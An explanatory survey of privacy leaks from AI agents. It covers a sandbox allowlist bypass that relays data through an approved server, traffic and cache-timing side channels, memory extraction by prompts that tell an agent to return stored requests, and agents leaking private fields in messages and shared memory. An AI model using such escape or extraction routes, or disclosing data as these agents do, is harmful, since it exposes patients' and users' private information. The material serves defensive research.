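In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let data leave through an approved server. An allowlist is meant to stop code in the sandbox from contacting any destination the customer has not approved. Vercel's firewall runs outside the virtual machine, so a hostile program inside cannot switch it off. When the program starts an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the requested site's name and compares it with the list. If the name is listed, the firewall normally lets the connection through without decrypting it.

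AIR's researchers got around that check without breaking it by exploiting the way some servers handle digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sandbox contacted only an approved server, which then passed the data to a server controlled by the attacker. The firewall could detect only connections that the customer had allowed.

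On October 13, Smalley reported that Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a patch and did not yet know how the patch would work. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but could not rule out an attack. Vercel had warned of the general danger two months earlier, when Tuttle's list of ways data can leave a sandbox included a trusted service that becomes a relay.

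EchoLeak depended on a similar gap. In both cases, the list of approved destinations controlled the first connection but not what the approved server did next. A shorter list reduces the number of servers that could act as relays, and blocking the network completely removes this route. Tuttle notes that many tasks then become impractical, but the effect depends on the task. The program that looks for a free appointment needs only the clinic's own file, so the clinic could run it without a network connection, whereas the search for advice about levodopa has to reach someone outside.

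## What do timing and encrypted traffic reveal?

When the clinic's assistant searches for advice about levodopa, encryption hides the query from everyone between the clinic and the search company, but it leaves the size, timing and direction of each message visible. An observer can compare this pattern with earlier recordings of traffic and guess what the assistant is doing.

### What encryption leaves visible

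Computers send data over a network in packets. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles what a packet contains but barely changes its length:

encrypted size = original size + a small constant

Many language model services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose a model streams "Take it at seven" one word at a time. Including spaces, the pieces are 4, 3, 3 and 6 characters long. If encryption and formatting add 100 bytes to each piece, someone watching the network sees packets of 104, 103, 103 and 106 bytes. Many other phrases would produce the same four sizes, but a reply of several hundred tokens produces a much more distinctive sequence of sizes.

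Timing also reveals information about the text. A longer answer takes longer to finish, and some techniques for speeding up models produce predictable text faster than surprising text.

### Recognising a topic from a streamed reply

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal what a conversation is about. The observer only records encrypted traffic, as an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi could. The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers sent 100 versions of that question to each of 28 models, 100 times per version, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognise the target topic and tested it on 20 versions not used in training.

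The main score averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the software flags. McDonald and Bar Or put the score for random guessing at 50%. The attack scored above 97% on 17 of the models, and its lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite.

The chance level is that high because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. On a real network the proportion might be one in 10,000. The researchers project that even at that proportion, for 17 models, an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

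The test was too small to establish this. It contained at most 11,716 unrelated questions, and zero false alarms on that many is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer watching 10,000 ordinary conversations and one about money laundering would raise two or three false alarms and have a one-in-five chance of catching the real one. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, also cautions that the precision figures are projections.

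### Why tool use leaves a richer pattern

A chat reply arrives as a fairly even stream of small packets, but an agent pauses to use tools, and each tool has its own delay and kind of result. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded these differences in GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. A web search produced one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. An image request produced some text, then a wait, then a large burst. The tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so an observer near the user could not see the tool calls, but could see the pauses and bursts they caused.

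Bookings at the clinic would differ in the same way. Booking a routine blood test requires the patient's record and the appointment file, while Anna's booking also requires a web search and a message to the transport firm.

Zhang and colleagues built a system called AgentPrint to identify which GPT a person is using. The observer is on the user's local network or somewhere along the route to the provider, and knows when a conversation starts. There were 50 candidates, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. AgentPrint achieved an average F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall:

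F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. For example, a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.3 gives 0.45, although their ordinary average is 0.6. When the test also included GPTs outside the 50, the score was 0.848. Both test scores include the browser's connections to other websites during the conversation. With only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812.

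Just knowing which agent someone uses can reveal private information about them. A language model assessed 12,432 popular GPTs and judged that using one would directly reveal something about a person's health in 110 cases and hint at it in another 346.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the set of agents they use. AgentPrint named three broad job groups for each person, and the right one was among them for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real people. But always naming the three largest groups would have scored about 52% and 67%. AgentPrint's first guess improved more on the baseline for the real people, since it was right for 46% of them and always guessing "manager" would have been right for 27%. The data on real people came from a survey in which they chose agents from a list, not from recorded traffic. The researchers then added errors to those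 choices at the rate AgentPrint makes them.

### Models, prompts and teams of agents

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a larger set of recordings in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. It has 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model, made by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 models. It also has recordings of small teams of agents working on shared tasks, but their number is given as 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the methods section.

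The observer sees only the size, direction and time of each packet, and has labelled examples of every candidate. For the teams of agents, the observer sees the traffic between the agents and their model but not the messages they send one another.

| What the observer guesses | Candidates | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | 10 models | 10% | 95.7% |
| What kind of prompt the user sent, judging from the reply's traffic | 6 kinds, such as coding or summarising | 16.7% | 67.4% |
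| What kind of task a team of agents is doing | 10 kinds, such as clinical reasoning or contract analysis | 10% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the team is organised |

These are the figures from the detailed results. The abstract gives higher ones: 97.7%, 76.7% and up to 90.7%.

The pattern of bursts, or runs of packets in the same direction, was the most useful clue to which model was answering. The number of bytes in each burst of a reply provided an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely models. Removing every feature based on individual packet sizes left accuracy at 95.8%, because the bursts carried much the same information.

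For the teams, Pouryousef and colleagues also removed all size information, leaving mainly the timing, order and number of messages. Accuracy fell to between 54.0% and 58.7%, still more than five times chance. An observer who saw the full traffic of only one agent in a team was right 66.5% or 78.0% of the time, again depending on how the team was organised.

### When a fast reply reveals someone else's text

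Another timing leak requires no access to the network, and any customer of a model provider may be able to exploit it. To save work, providers keep the calculations for a prompt for a while and reuse them if another prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI turns on this prompt caching by default for models that support it. Reuse makes the first token arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

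Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared reply times for 250 of these second prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts. The tests found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. In most cases, reply times separated the two groups of prompts with an average precision of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

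The attack works best for confirming a long text that the attacker already has. With short prompts, accuracy fell to chance. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token, so they could not recover an unknown prompt word by word. Measurements are also hard to repeat because the attacker's own guess enters the cache. An attacker could test whether someone had submitted a particular long medical report, but would struggle to learn the name of one drug at the end of a standard form.

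After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, organisations never share caches on its models, and some platforms also keep a separate cache for each workspace within an organisation.

Even so, this may not separate the clinic's callers from one another. The health desk, the patients and their relatives all reach the model through the clinic's account, so they are one customer to the provider. The clinic would have to separate their caches itself. A text filter could not detect this leak because, as Anthropic notes, the response is the same with or without the cache.

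Gu and colleagues conclude that separate caches for each user would stop this leak between users and keep much of the speed, because different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings. A provider could also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones, which would still save computing power but lose the faster response. Switching caching off would lose the speed and the computing savings, along with OpenAI's discount of up to 95% on reused tokens.

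### Padding, batching and delay

Other defences change the traffic itself. Padding adds random text to each packet to disguise its length, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked less well on it than on most models.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
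|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per packet; the researchers did not measure how much |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The researchers tested padding on live traffic from Microsoft's Azure service and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. In the simulations, batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus already sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99.1% on it.

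OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although the attack still scored 92.9% after the fix. A high score doesn't make the attack practical when the target is rare. Before the fix, the attack scored 93.4% on the same model in the main test, but with one target in 10,000 conversations, its projected precision was only 1.5% at a recall of 20%, so nearly every flag would have been wrong.

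That reassurance applies when someone is searching a whole network for a rare topic, but not when an employer already suspects Anna's diagnosis. Padding also does not hide the order and timing of an agent's steps, which were enough to identify team tasks more than half the time without size information.

Random delays would blur the timing, but none of these studies measured how well they work. An observer can average out the delays over many replies. If a drug search adds one second and the random delay has a standard deviation of two seconds, a single reply reveals little. The average delay over 100 replies has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, so the extra second would stand out.

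### Does this work outside the laboratory?

Laboratory accuracy may not hold on a real network, where people use several programs at once and connections vary. None of the three traffic studies tested its attack on the ordinary traffic of real users. AgentPrint recorded traffic on three computers in Singapore running one agent at a time. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and captured the teams' traffic inside a single computer.

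Accuracy also drops when conditions differ from those in training. When software was trained on teams in which every agent talks to every other and tested on teams coordinated by a central planner, or the reverse, its average accuracy at recognising the same tasks fell from 83% to 52%. Rewording prompts lowered the score for identifying models from 93.2% to 69.5%. The published scores are therefore poor estimates of what an internet provider could do today.

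But some laboratory conditions make the attack harder. The benchmark hides the addresses at each end of a connection, which a real observer can usually see. Knowing only that the clinic sent a message to a patient-transport firm is informative. An observer can also record training traffic from the same public service over the same network, and can watch one person for months. McDonald and Bar Or found that their attack on GPT-4o kept improving as they gave it more training data.

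The objection is a good reason to doubt any particular accuracy figure, but it does not set an upper bound on leakage. A clinic that relies on network noise cannot know how much protection it gets, or whether a better classifier will remove that protection.

A filter cannot provide that limit either, because even a perfect one would not hide the extra time the assistant spends looking up levodopa. If a routine booking takes 8 seconds and one with a drug search takes 20, the clinic could hide the difference from callers by making everyone wait 20 seconds. To hide it from someone watching the network, the assistant would also have to run a dummy search for every patient who takes no medication. Neither a guarantee about text nor a formal model that leaves out time requires these measures, so both can be satisfied while the delay reveals the diagnosis.

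## What changes when an agent keeps a memory?

The clinic can hide what the assistant did during one booking by making every caller wait 20 seconds. But the note the assistant saved about Anna Berg remains after the call, and the assistant may retrieve it weeks later for another caller. Memory therefore gives observers more chances to learn the same secret. It also creates copies of the secret that Anna and the caller may not know about.

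### What happens to a stored note

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for agent memory. After each session, the software writes something to long-term storage, such as the full conversation, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary. For each entry, it also calculates an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning. Texts about similar subjects have similar embeddings, so when a new request arrives, the software finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to the request's and adds their text to the model's context.

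In the clinic, Anna's booking could leave these copies:

| Copy | What it contains | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation record | The whole booking, including the search results | The clinic's administrators and the company that hosts the memory |
| Key fact or summary | "Berg, early slots, levodopa at seven" | The same people, and users if the product has a memory page |
| Embedding | Numbers that represent the note's meaning | Whoever runs the search index |
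| Retrieved text | The note, inside a later session | The model's provider, and anyone the agent passes it to |
| Backups and logs | Any of the above | Whoever maintains them |

A user may see only part of what an agent has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations, without asking the agents to remember anything. After deleting the chat history but keeping the memory, they could still find 80.7% of the details in ChatGPT and 31.3% in Claude.

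Questions about specific details revealed more than the memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points (31 for ChatGPT and zero for Claude). Some of the gap may come from chats the services had not fully deleted rather than from a hidden part of the memory.

An agent's memory can also contain guesses. In a small pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models started with three facts about a person and updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's final profiles averaged 125 inferred attributes. The instructions encouraged this by telling models to keep earlier attributes, but GPT-4o-mini ended with only 27 under the same instructions. If the clinic deleted every mention of levodopa, it could still miss an entry that lists Parkinson's disease as likely.

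### Why a limit per session does not cap the total

Without a memory, the assistant has Anna's medication in its context only when it opens her record. It cannot reveal the drug while booking an appointment for her colleague, because nothing in that session depends on her medication. With a memory, it may retrieve the note in any later session, and each of those sessions gives an observer another chance to learn what she takes.

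Limits for separate sessions add up just as limits for separate exchanges do. Even a low cap on each session leaves the total without an upper limit unless the clinic deletes the note or keeps counting sessions for as long as the note exists.

The same thing happens with plain mistakes. If the assistant has probability p of mentioning the drug in a session, and the sessions are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n sessions is:

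1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each session independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 33% after 40 sessions and 63% after 100. A developer who tested single sessions would record a 99% success rate.

An agent with its memory feature switched off can still carry information between sessions when its earlier outputs return as inputs, for example in an email thread or a file that it edits every week.

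### How violations accumulate over tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) measured this accumulation for 10 invented people, each with an average of 147 attributes on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, a model receives all of that person's memories and writes the message.

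The same attribute can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. To label the attributes for each task, the researchers had GPT-5 adopt three attitudes to privacy, ranging from distrustful to unconcerned, and kept a label only when all three agreed. The average task had about 7 attributes to share and 84 to withhold.

An attribute counts as violated if the model ever reveals it in a task where it should have withheld it. With n responses to each task, the score is:

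Violation@n = share of attributes that the model reveals in at least one of n responses to at least one task that should exclude them

Violations accumulate, so the score cannot fall as GPT-5 completes more tasks or gives more responses. The score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If GPT-5 had leaked as little on every task as on the first, the score could have reached 4% at most, so the model must have leaked more on later tasks on average. With five responses to each task, the score was 25.1%, because the model revealed different attributes when given the same prompt again.

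Some violations disclosed information that had little to do with the task. In one example, a message to a university's financial aid office about a change in income also reported a higher dose of blood-pressure medication.

A model that revealed nothing would have no violations but would be useless, so the researchers also measured completeness, the share of necessary attributes that the model included. The table shows six of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier.

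| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations but also left out more necessary information than any other model. Stricter privacy instructions lowered both violations and completeness for GPT-5. But the trade-off is not fixed, since GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both measures. As the number of attributes a task should exclude increased, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same. An assistant that learns more about its user may therefore reveal more information it should withhold, with no improvement in how well it completes tasks.

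These scores probably miss some leaks, because the judge model counted an attribute only if the message stated its entire value. GPT-5 also wrote the labels, which could bias the results in its favour. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Training a model to use memories selectively

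Training can make this problem worse or better. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for helpfulness left models less able to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones on CIMemories. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents SELFCI, a training method meant to improve that judgement.

SELFCI first has the model explain why each detail in a practice task should be shared or withheld. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for sharing and the other given the reasons for withholding. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards those of both teachers, which favours tokens that are likely under both.

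On CIMemories, Qwen3-4B-Instruct without further training reached a Violation@5 of about 26% after 48 tasks. A version trained with a single reward for correct disclosure decisions reached about 21%, while the version trained with SELFCI stayed below 5%. On SELFCI's main test, the training only slightly lowered the score for keeping necessary information, from 65.8% to 64.1%.

Even so, 5% of a profile with 147 attributes is about seven private details. The improvement was also much smaller on PrivacyLens, a benchmark for agents that use tools, where the share of final actions that leaked fell from 56.6% to 47.1%. The researchers tested only final responses and actions, so the model could still put a private detail in an earlier tool call or a new memory.

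### Secrets that no single session contains

A memory can also reveal something the user never told the agent. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user will attend counselling there on that date. The agent might then mention the counselling in a packing list.

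This is the mosaic effect spread over time. A check on each session cannot reliably prevent it, because when the agent stores the date, the later session that makes the date sensitive has not happened yet.

The researchers built 288 such cases, none with a task that required the secret. They tested six memory systems with the same small model, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three replies. Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full history and zero when it received none.

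The links between records mattered as much as the sensitive words in them. When the researchers replaced the names and codes linking the records but left the service, place and date visible, disclosure with one memory system, MemGPT, fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. A filter that searched each record for sensitive words would have treated both versions the same.

Retrieving only one record at a time prevented all the disclosures in two memory systems but also reduced the number of completed tasks. Filtering the final reply with a second model that was given what each task permitted reduced disclosure to zero in one system and 0.3% in the other, without lowering task completion. So an output filter can stop this leak in replies if someone specifies what the recipient may know, but it can't stop the leak in search queries.

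### When a shared memory moves the leak

In an organisation, several people's agents may share the same memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 scenarios about teams that share a system of agents. Each fact has one label stating whether the task needs it and another listing the team members who may see it.

Suppose an employee cannot meet at ten because of a medical appointment. A scheduling agent needs the time but not the reason, so passing on the reason is an appropriateness violation. If only human resources may know the reason, storing it where a colleague's agent can read it is a visibility violation.

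In one test, each user had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents could message one another directly. The researchers then gave each agent a private memory and access to a shared one. Under the strictest privacy instruction, appropriateness violations in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But total visibility violations rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it, depending on the privacy instruction.

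The agents sent fewer messages because they could read the shared memory instead, so private facts moved from the messages to the memory. Someone who audited only the messages would miss this and conclude that memory had improved privacy. The shared memory did help the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the information they needed.

A visibility violation in memory means that the wrong person's agent could read a fact, whether or not it did. Human annotators also disagreed with about a fifth of the visibility labels. On the other hand, the memory lasted for only one run, so the test left out accumulation across tasks.

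### Extracting other people's requests

If many users share one memory, any of them may be able to extract what the others have written. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and another that shops online. Each agent handles a new request by retrieving three or four similar past requests as examples. The past requests themselves can be private, since a clinician's question about treatment may reveal a patient's condition.

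The researchers acted as ordinary users and wrote prompts that told the agent to return the past requests it had retrieved from memory. With 200 requests in each memory, 30 prompts extracted 50 requests from the health-record agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health-record agent had retrieved 55 different requests during the attack, so it revealed nearly all the stored requests that reached its context. The attack was limited mainly because different prompts often retrieved the same requests.

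The attacker extracted more requests from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. The same number of prompts extracted 31 requests from the health-record agent when its memory held 50, and 59 when it held 500. A filter on the final reply could miss the attack on the shopping agent, because that agent typed other people's requests into the shop's search box. Both agents used GPT-4o, and newer models may refuse such prompts more often.

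### Summaries, and what they leave behind

A memory that keeps only summaries contains less to extract. Chen and colleagues hid random codes in 500 sets of past conversations and tried to make an agent repeat them. Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes on average when the memory stored whole conversations and 29% when it stored only key facts. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 70% to 28%. Both rates fell by about 60%, while the models' scores on questions about the user fell by only about five percentage points.

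Retrieving fewer entries was a less effective defence. With whole conversations in memory, the share of codes Gemma revealed fell from about 90% to 47% as the number of retrieved entries fell from six to one, but its score on questions about the user also fell, from 66% to 46%.

However, a summary of a conversation is likely to leave out a random code, while a useful summary of Anna's booking would still mention levodopa. The clinic should therefore expect less protection than these figures suggest.

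Summaries also make deletion harder. In a smaller test on 50 sets of conversations, the researchers deleted each code from the original record but left the summary unchanged. The agent could still reveal the code in about 20% of cases, no fewer than before. Three methods that also changed the summary reduced this to zero: writing a new summary from the cleaned record, deleting the code from both places, and replacing it with a redaction mark.

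A test of this size could find zero cases even if the true rate were a few per cent. The test also checked only for exact copies of the code. If the clinic deleted "levodopa" from a summary that also mentioned a tremor, a test like this would find nothing wrong.

Deletion in commercial products is harder to check from outside. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the agents again. Average disclosure rates ranged from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, but details with few possible values, such as sexual orientation, are easier to guess.

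The results also varied within one product. Copilot revealed the detail in response to 23.8% of direct questions after ordinary conversations, but only 1.9% after conversations that included pasted text with words such as "remember". The audit is good evidence that the delete button did not always remove everything within two days, but it does not show whether the surviving copy was in a summary, a cache or somewhere else.

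### What deletion and separation can guarantee

If the clinic deletes Anna's note and either deletes every copy derived from it or recalculates those copies without it, the memory will reveal nothing more about the note in any number of later sessions. This resembles strict unlearning, but is easier in a database than in a model's weights because software can find an entry and rebuild whatever depends on it. Doing this reliably requires a record of which summaries, embeddings and inferred attributes came from which conversation.

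Deleting the note does not undo earlier disclosures, such as the search query about levodopa or past replies to the health desk. If the assistant used the note to schedule a series of early appointments, the calendar will still reflect Anna's medication.

Separating memories by user prevents one user's requests from searching another user's entries. Software outside the model can enforce this by checking the account before it retrieves anything, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgement. This separation would have stopped the attacks by Wang and colleagues, provided that nobody could log in as someone else. But it does not stop an agent from passing a user's own memories to an outside tool, as *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

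Keeping each user's memory separate also does not stop an agent from telling a landlord about its user's health. In a test by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini wrote emails to a third party, and 31.9% of the attempts disclosed a stored detail that was not in the current conversation. Gemini took each detail from its own user's memory but sent it to someone who should not have received it.

The clinic would also have to decide whose memory should hold the note. The health desk's request led the assistant to Anna's levodopa, so a system that files memories by caller would put the note in the employer's memory. The health desk could then read what Anna wants to keep from it, even though the separation between memories worked correctly. To avoid this, the clinic would have to file the note under Anna, list who may see it, and apply the same restrictions to every later copy, which is a task for information-flow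 control.

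## What changes when several agents work together?

Even if the clinic files the note under Anna Berg's name and lets only one agent read it, that agent may copy the note into a message when it hands part of the booking to another agent. Developers often have a coordinator agent split a task among worker agents, each with its own instructions and tools. A filter on the final reply never checks the messages between these agents, just as it never checked the message to the transport firm.

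### Clean replies, leaking messages

*AgentLeak* began with a similar case, in which a scheduling agent sent another agent a patient's complete medical record and then returned a clean appointment confirmation. The paper presents 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and its task needs three of them. *AgentLeak* counts a leak if any other private field appears in a channel, either word for word or in paraphrase.

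They named seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, shared memory, tool requests, tool results, logs, and files the agents produce. They measured the first three at scale on five models: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models all date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The tests produced 4,979 usable traces. Each trace records the same scenario run once with a single agent and once with two.

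| Where a private field leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | No such channel | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | No such channel | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With an added agent, total exposure rose by more than half, even though the final outputs leaked less. The outputs may have leaked less because the coordinator received more structured instructions than the single agent. Someone who checked only the outputs would conclude that privacy had improved.

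In 41.7% of all traces, the output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. The paper's headline claim is that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but this uses the wrong denominator because it includes traces in which nothing leaked. A leak occurred in 68.9% of traces, so an output-only audit would have missed 41.7/68.9, or about 61%, of the leaking traces.

The audit would have missed a larger share of leaking traces for the models whose final outputs leaked least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs but in 28.1% of messages, so the audit would have missed about 88% of its leaking traces. For Mistral Large, which leaked in 47.5% of outputs, the audit would have missed about half.

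Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as a hidden instruction in a document. The paper partly attributes the high leakage in messages to these attacks, but it also reports a rate of 69.3% without any attack. A smaller attack-free test of four software frameworks for building teams of agents found rates of 28% to 35%. The attacks cannot explain that gap, so the 68.8% is better treated as the result of one test setup than as a general rate.

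### Has anything leaked if the agents trust one another?

A message between two of the clinic's own agents does not reach an outsider. If the guarantee concerns what Anna's employer learns, and the employer sees only the reply, the message reveals nothing to the employer and does not break that guarantee.

*AgentLeak* answers with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than a task requires, even internally. It distinguishes between violating this principle, increasing the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, in which the data reaches someone unauthorised. The benchmark measures violations and the conditions that increase the risk of a breach, and the paper does not claim that every unnecessary message is a breach.

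Health privacy law partly supports them. According to HHS, the US health department, the privacy rule generally limits the use and disclosure of health information to the minimum necessary, but exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment. The clinic could therefore have good reason to send Anna's diagnosis to a neurologist's agent but not to one that only books rooms. How the law applies to messages between software agents is still unsettled.

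An internal message becomes a disclosure when someone outside the permitted group can read it. This can happen in several ways:

- The system saves the message in a log, and an outside monitoring company has access to the log.
- The receiving agent runs on another company's model, so the message goes to that company's servers. The transport firm's booking agent is outside the clinic from the start.
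- An attacker takes control of the receiving agent through prompt injection and has it send out whatever the other agents told it.

Data minimisation limits the damage in all three cases, since an agent that knows only the appointment time has no diagnosis to reveal. But in a sample of 100 scenarios per model, the agents in *AgentLeak* put unnecessary private data into tool requests in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model.

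Extra copies also make it harder for people to exercise their rights. The UK's data protection regulator has warned that interactions between agents can make personal data difficult to find and correct, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

### More agents, more recipients

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, address the objection more directly by recording which agents had permission to receive each private field. They ran 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios with teams of two to ten agents. With the model Qwen3-32B, the share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% regardless of the team's size or layout.

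Adding agents mainly changed who received the information. In a hierarchy of seven agents with no attacker, a private field reached at least one of the added agents in 49.9% of scenarios, although none of those agents had permission to see it. Two-agent teams had no added agents, so their rate was zero by definition.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the framework. In the larger teams, private fields reached added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same model in eight frameworks, the overall leakage rate ranged from 43.4% in AutoGen to 0.3% in Google ADK. This suggests that a developer can avoid much of the leakage by choosing a different framework, although *AgentLeak* had found similar rates in four frameworks and described the problem as systemic.

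Models may also leak more private data when they write to an AI agent than when they write to a person. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave four of the *AgentLeak* models the same private data and privacy policy, and changed only the description of the recipient. In plain text, the leak rate rose from 83.3% for a human user to 94.8% for an AI agent. Both rates are so high because the requests were designed to provoke leaks.

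In a follow-up test, GPT-4o also revealed more to a human software engineer than to an ordinary user, and the difference between the engineer and the AI agent was too small to be conclusive. The model may reveal more to any technical recipient. The effect almost disappeared when models replied in JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers could not confirm it on Llama 3.3.

Agents can influence one another too. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents. An agent was eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. Privacy instructions lowered the leak rate, but it stayed above 37.8%.

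### Filtering the messages as well

A developer can extend the output filter to internal channels. *AgentLeak* presents a prototype that removes unnecessary private fields from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the failures were in tasks where one agent legitimately needed another's data.

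Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, is designed to avoid this problem by checking who will receive each private field. It let through 94.1% of permitted disclosures, while a filter that removed every private field it detected let through only 20.5%. Unauthorised disclosure was 29.3% with RECONS and 28.3% with the other filter, compared with 96.7% without a filter. Nearly all of RECONS's remaining failures occurred because the software did not detect the private information.

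### When every agent's answer is harmless

A filter that looks for private fields will also miss a secret that no single message contains. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies this mosaic effect across agents, which, as in the coin-flip example, reveal more together than they do separately. In one of the paper's examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions each in turn learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can then infer that he is worried about his heart.

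The 119 scenarios paired sensitive questions with harmless ones that also required answers from several agents, so the agents could not succeed by refusing every request to combine data. The attacker, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of the steps to take, so the results approximate the most it could extract. An attacker that had to devise its own plan might extract less.

Patil and colleagues compared several defences. With ordinary reasoning, each agent considers the request using only its own data. With the theory-of-mind defence, each agent also has a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions, and it estimates what the questioner already knows. With the consensus defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers, then vote, and a single vote is enough to block.

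| Defending model | Defence | Attacks that failed | Harmless tasks completed | Both in the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
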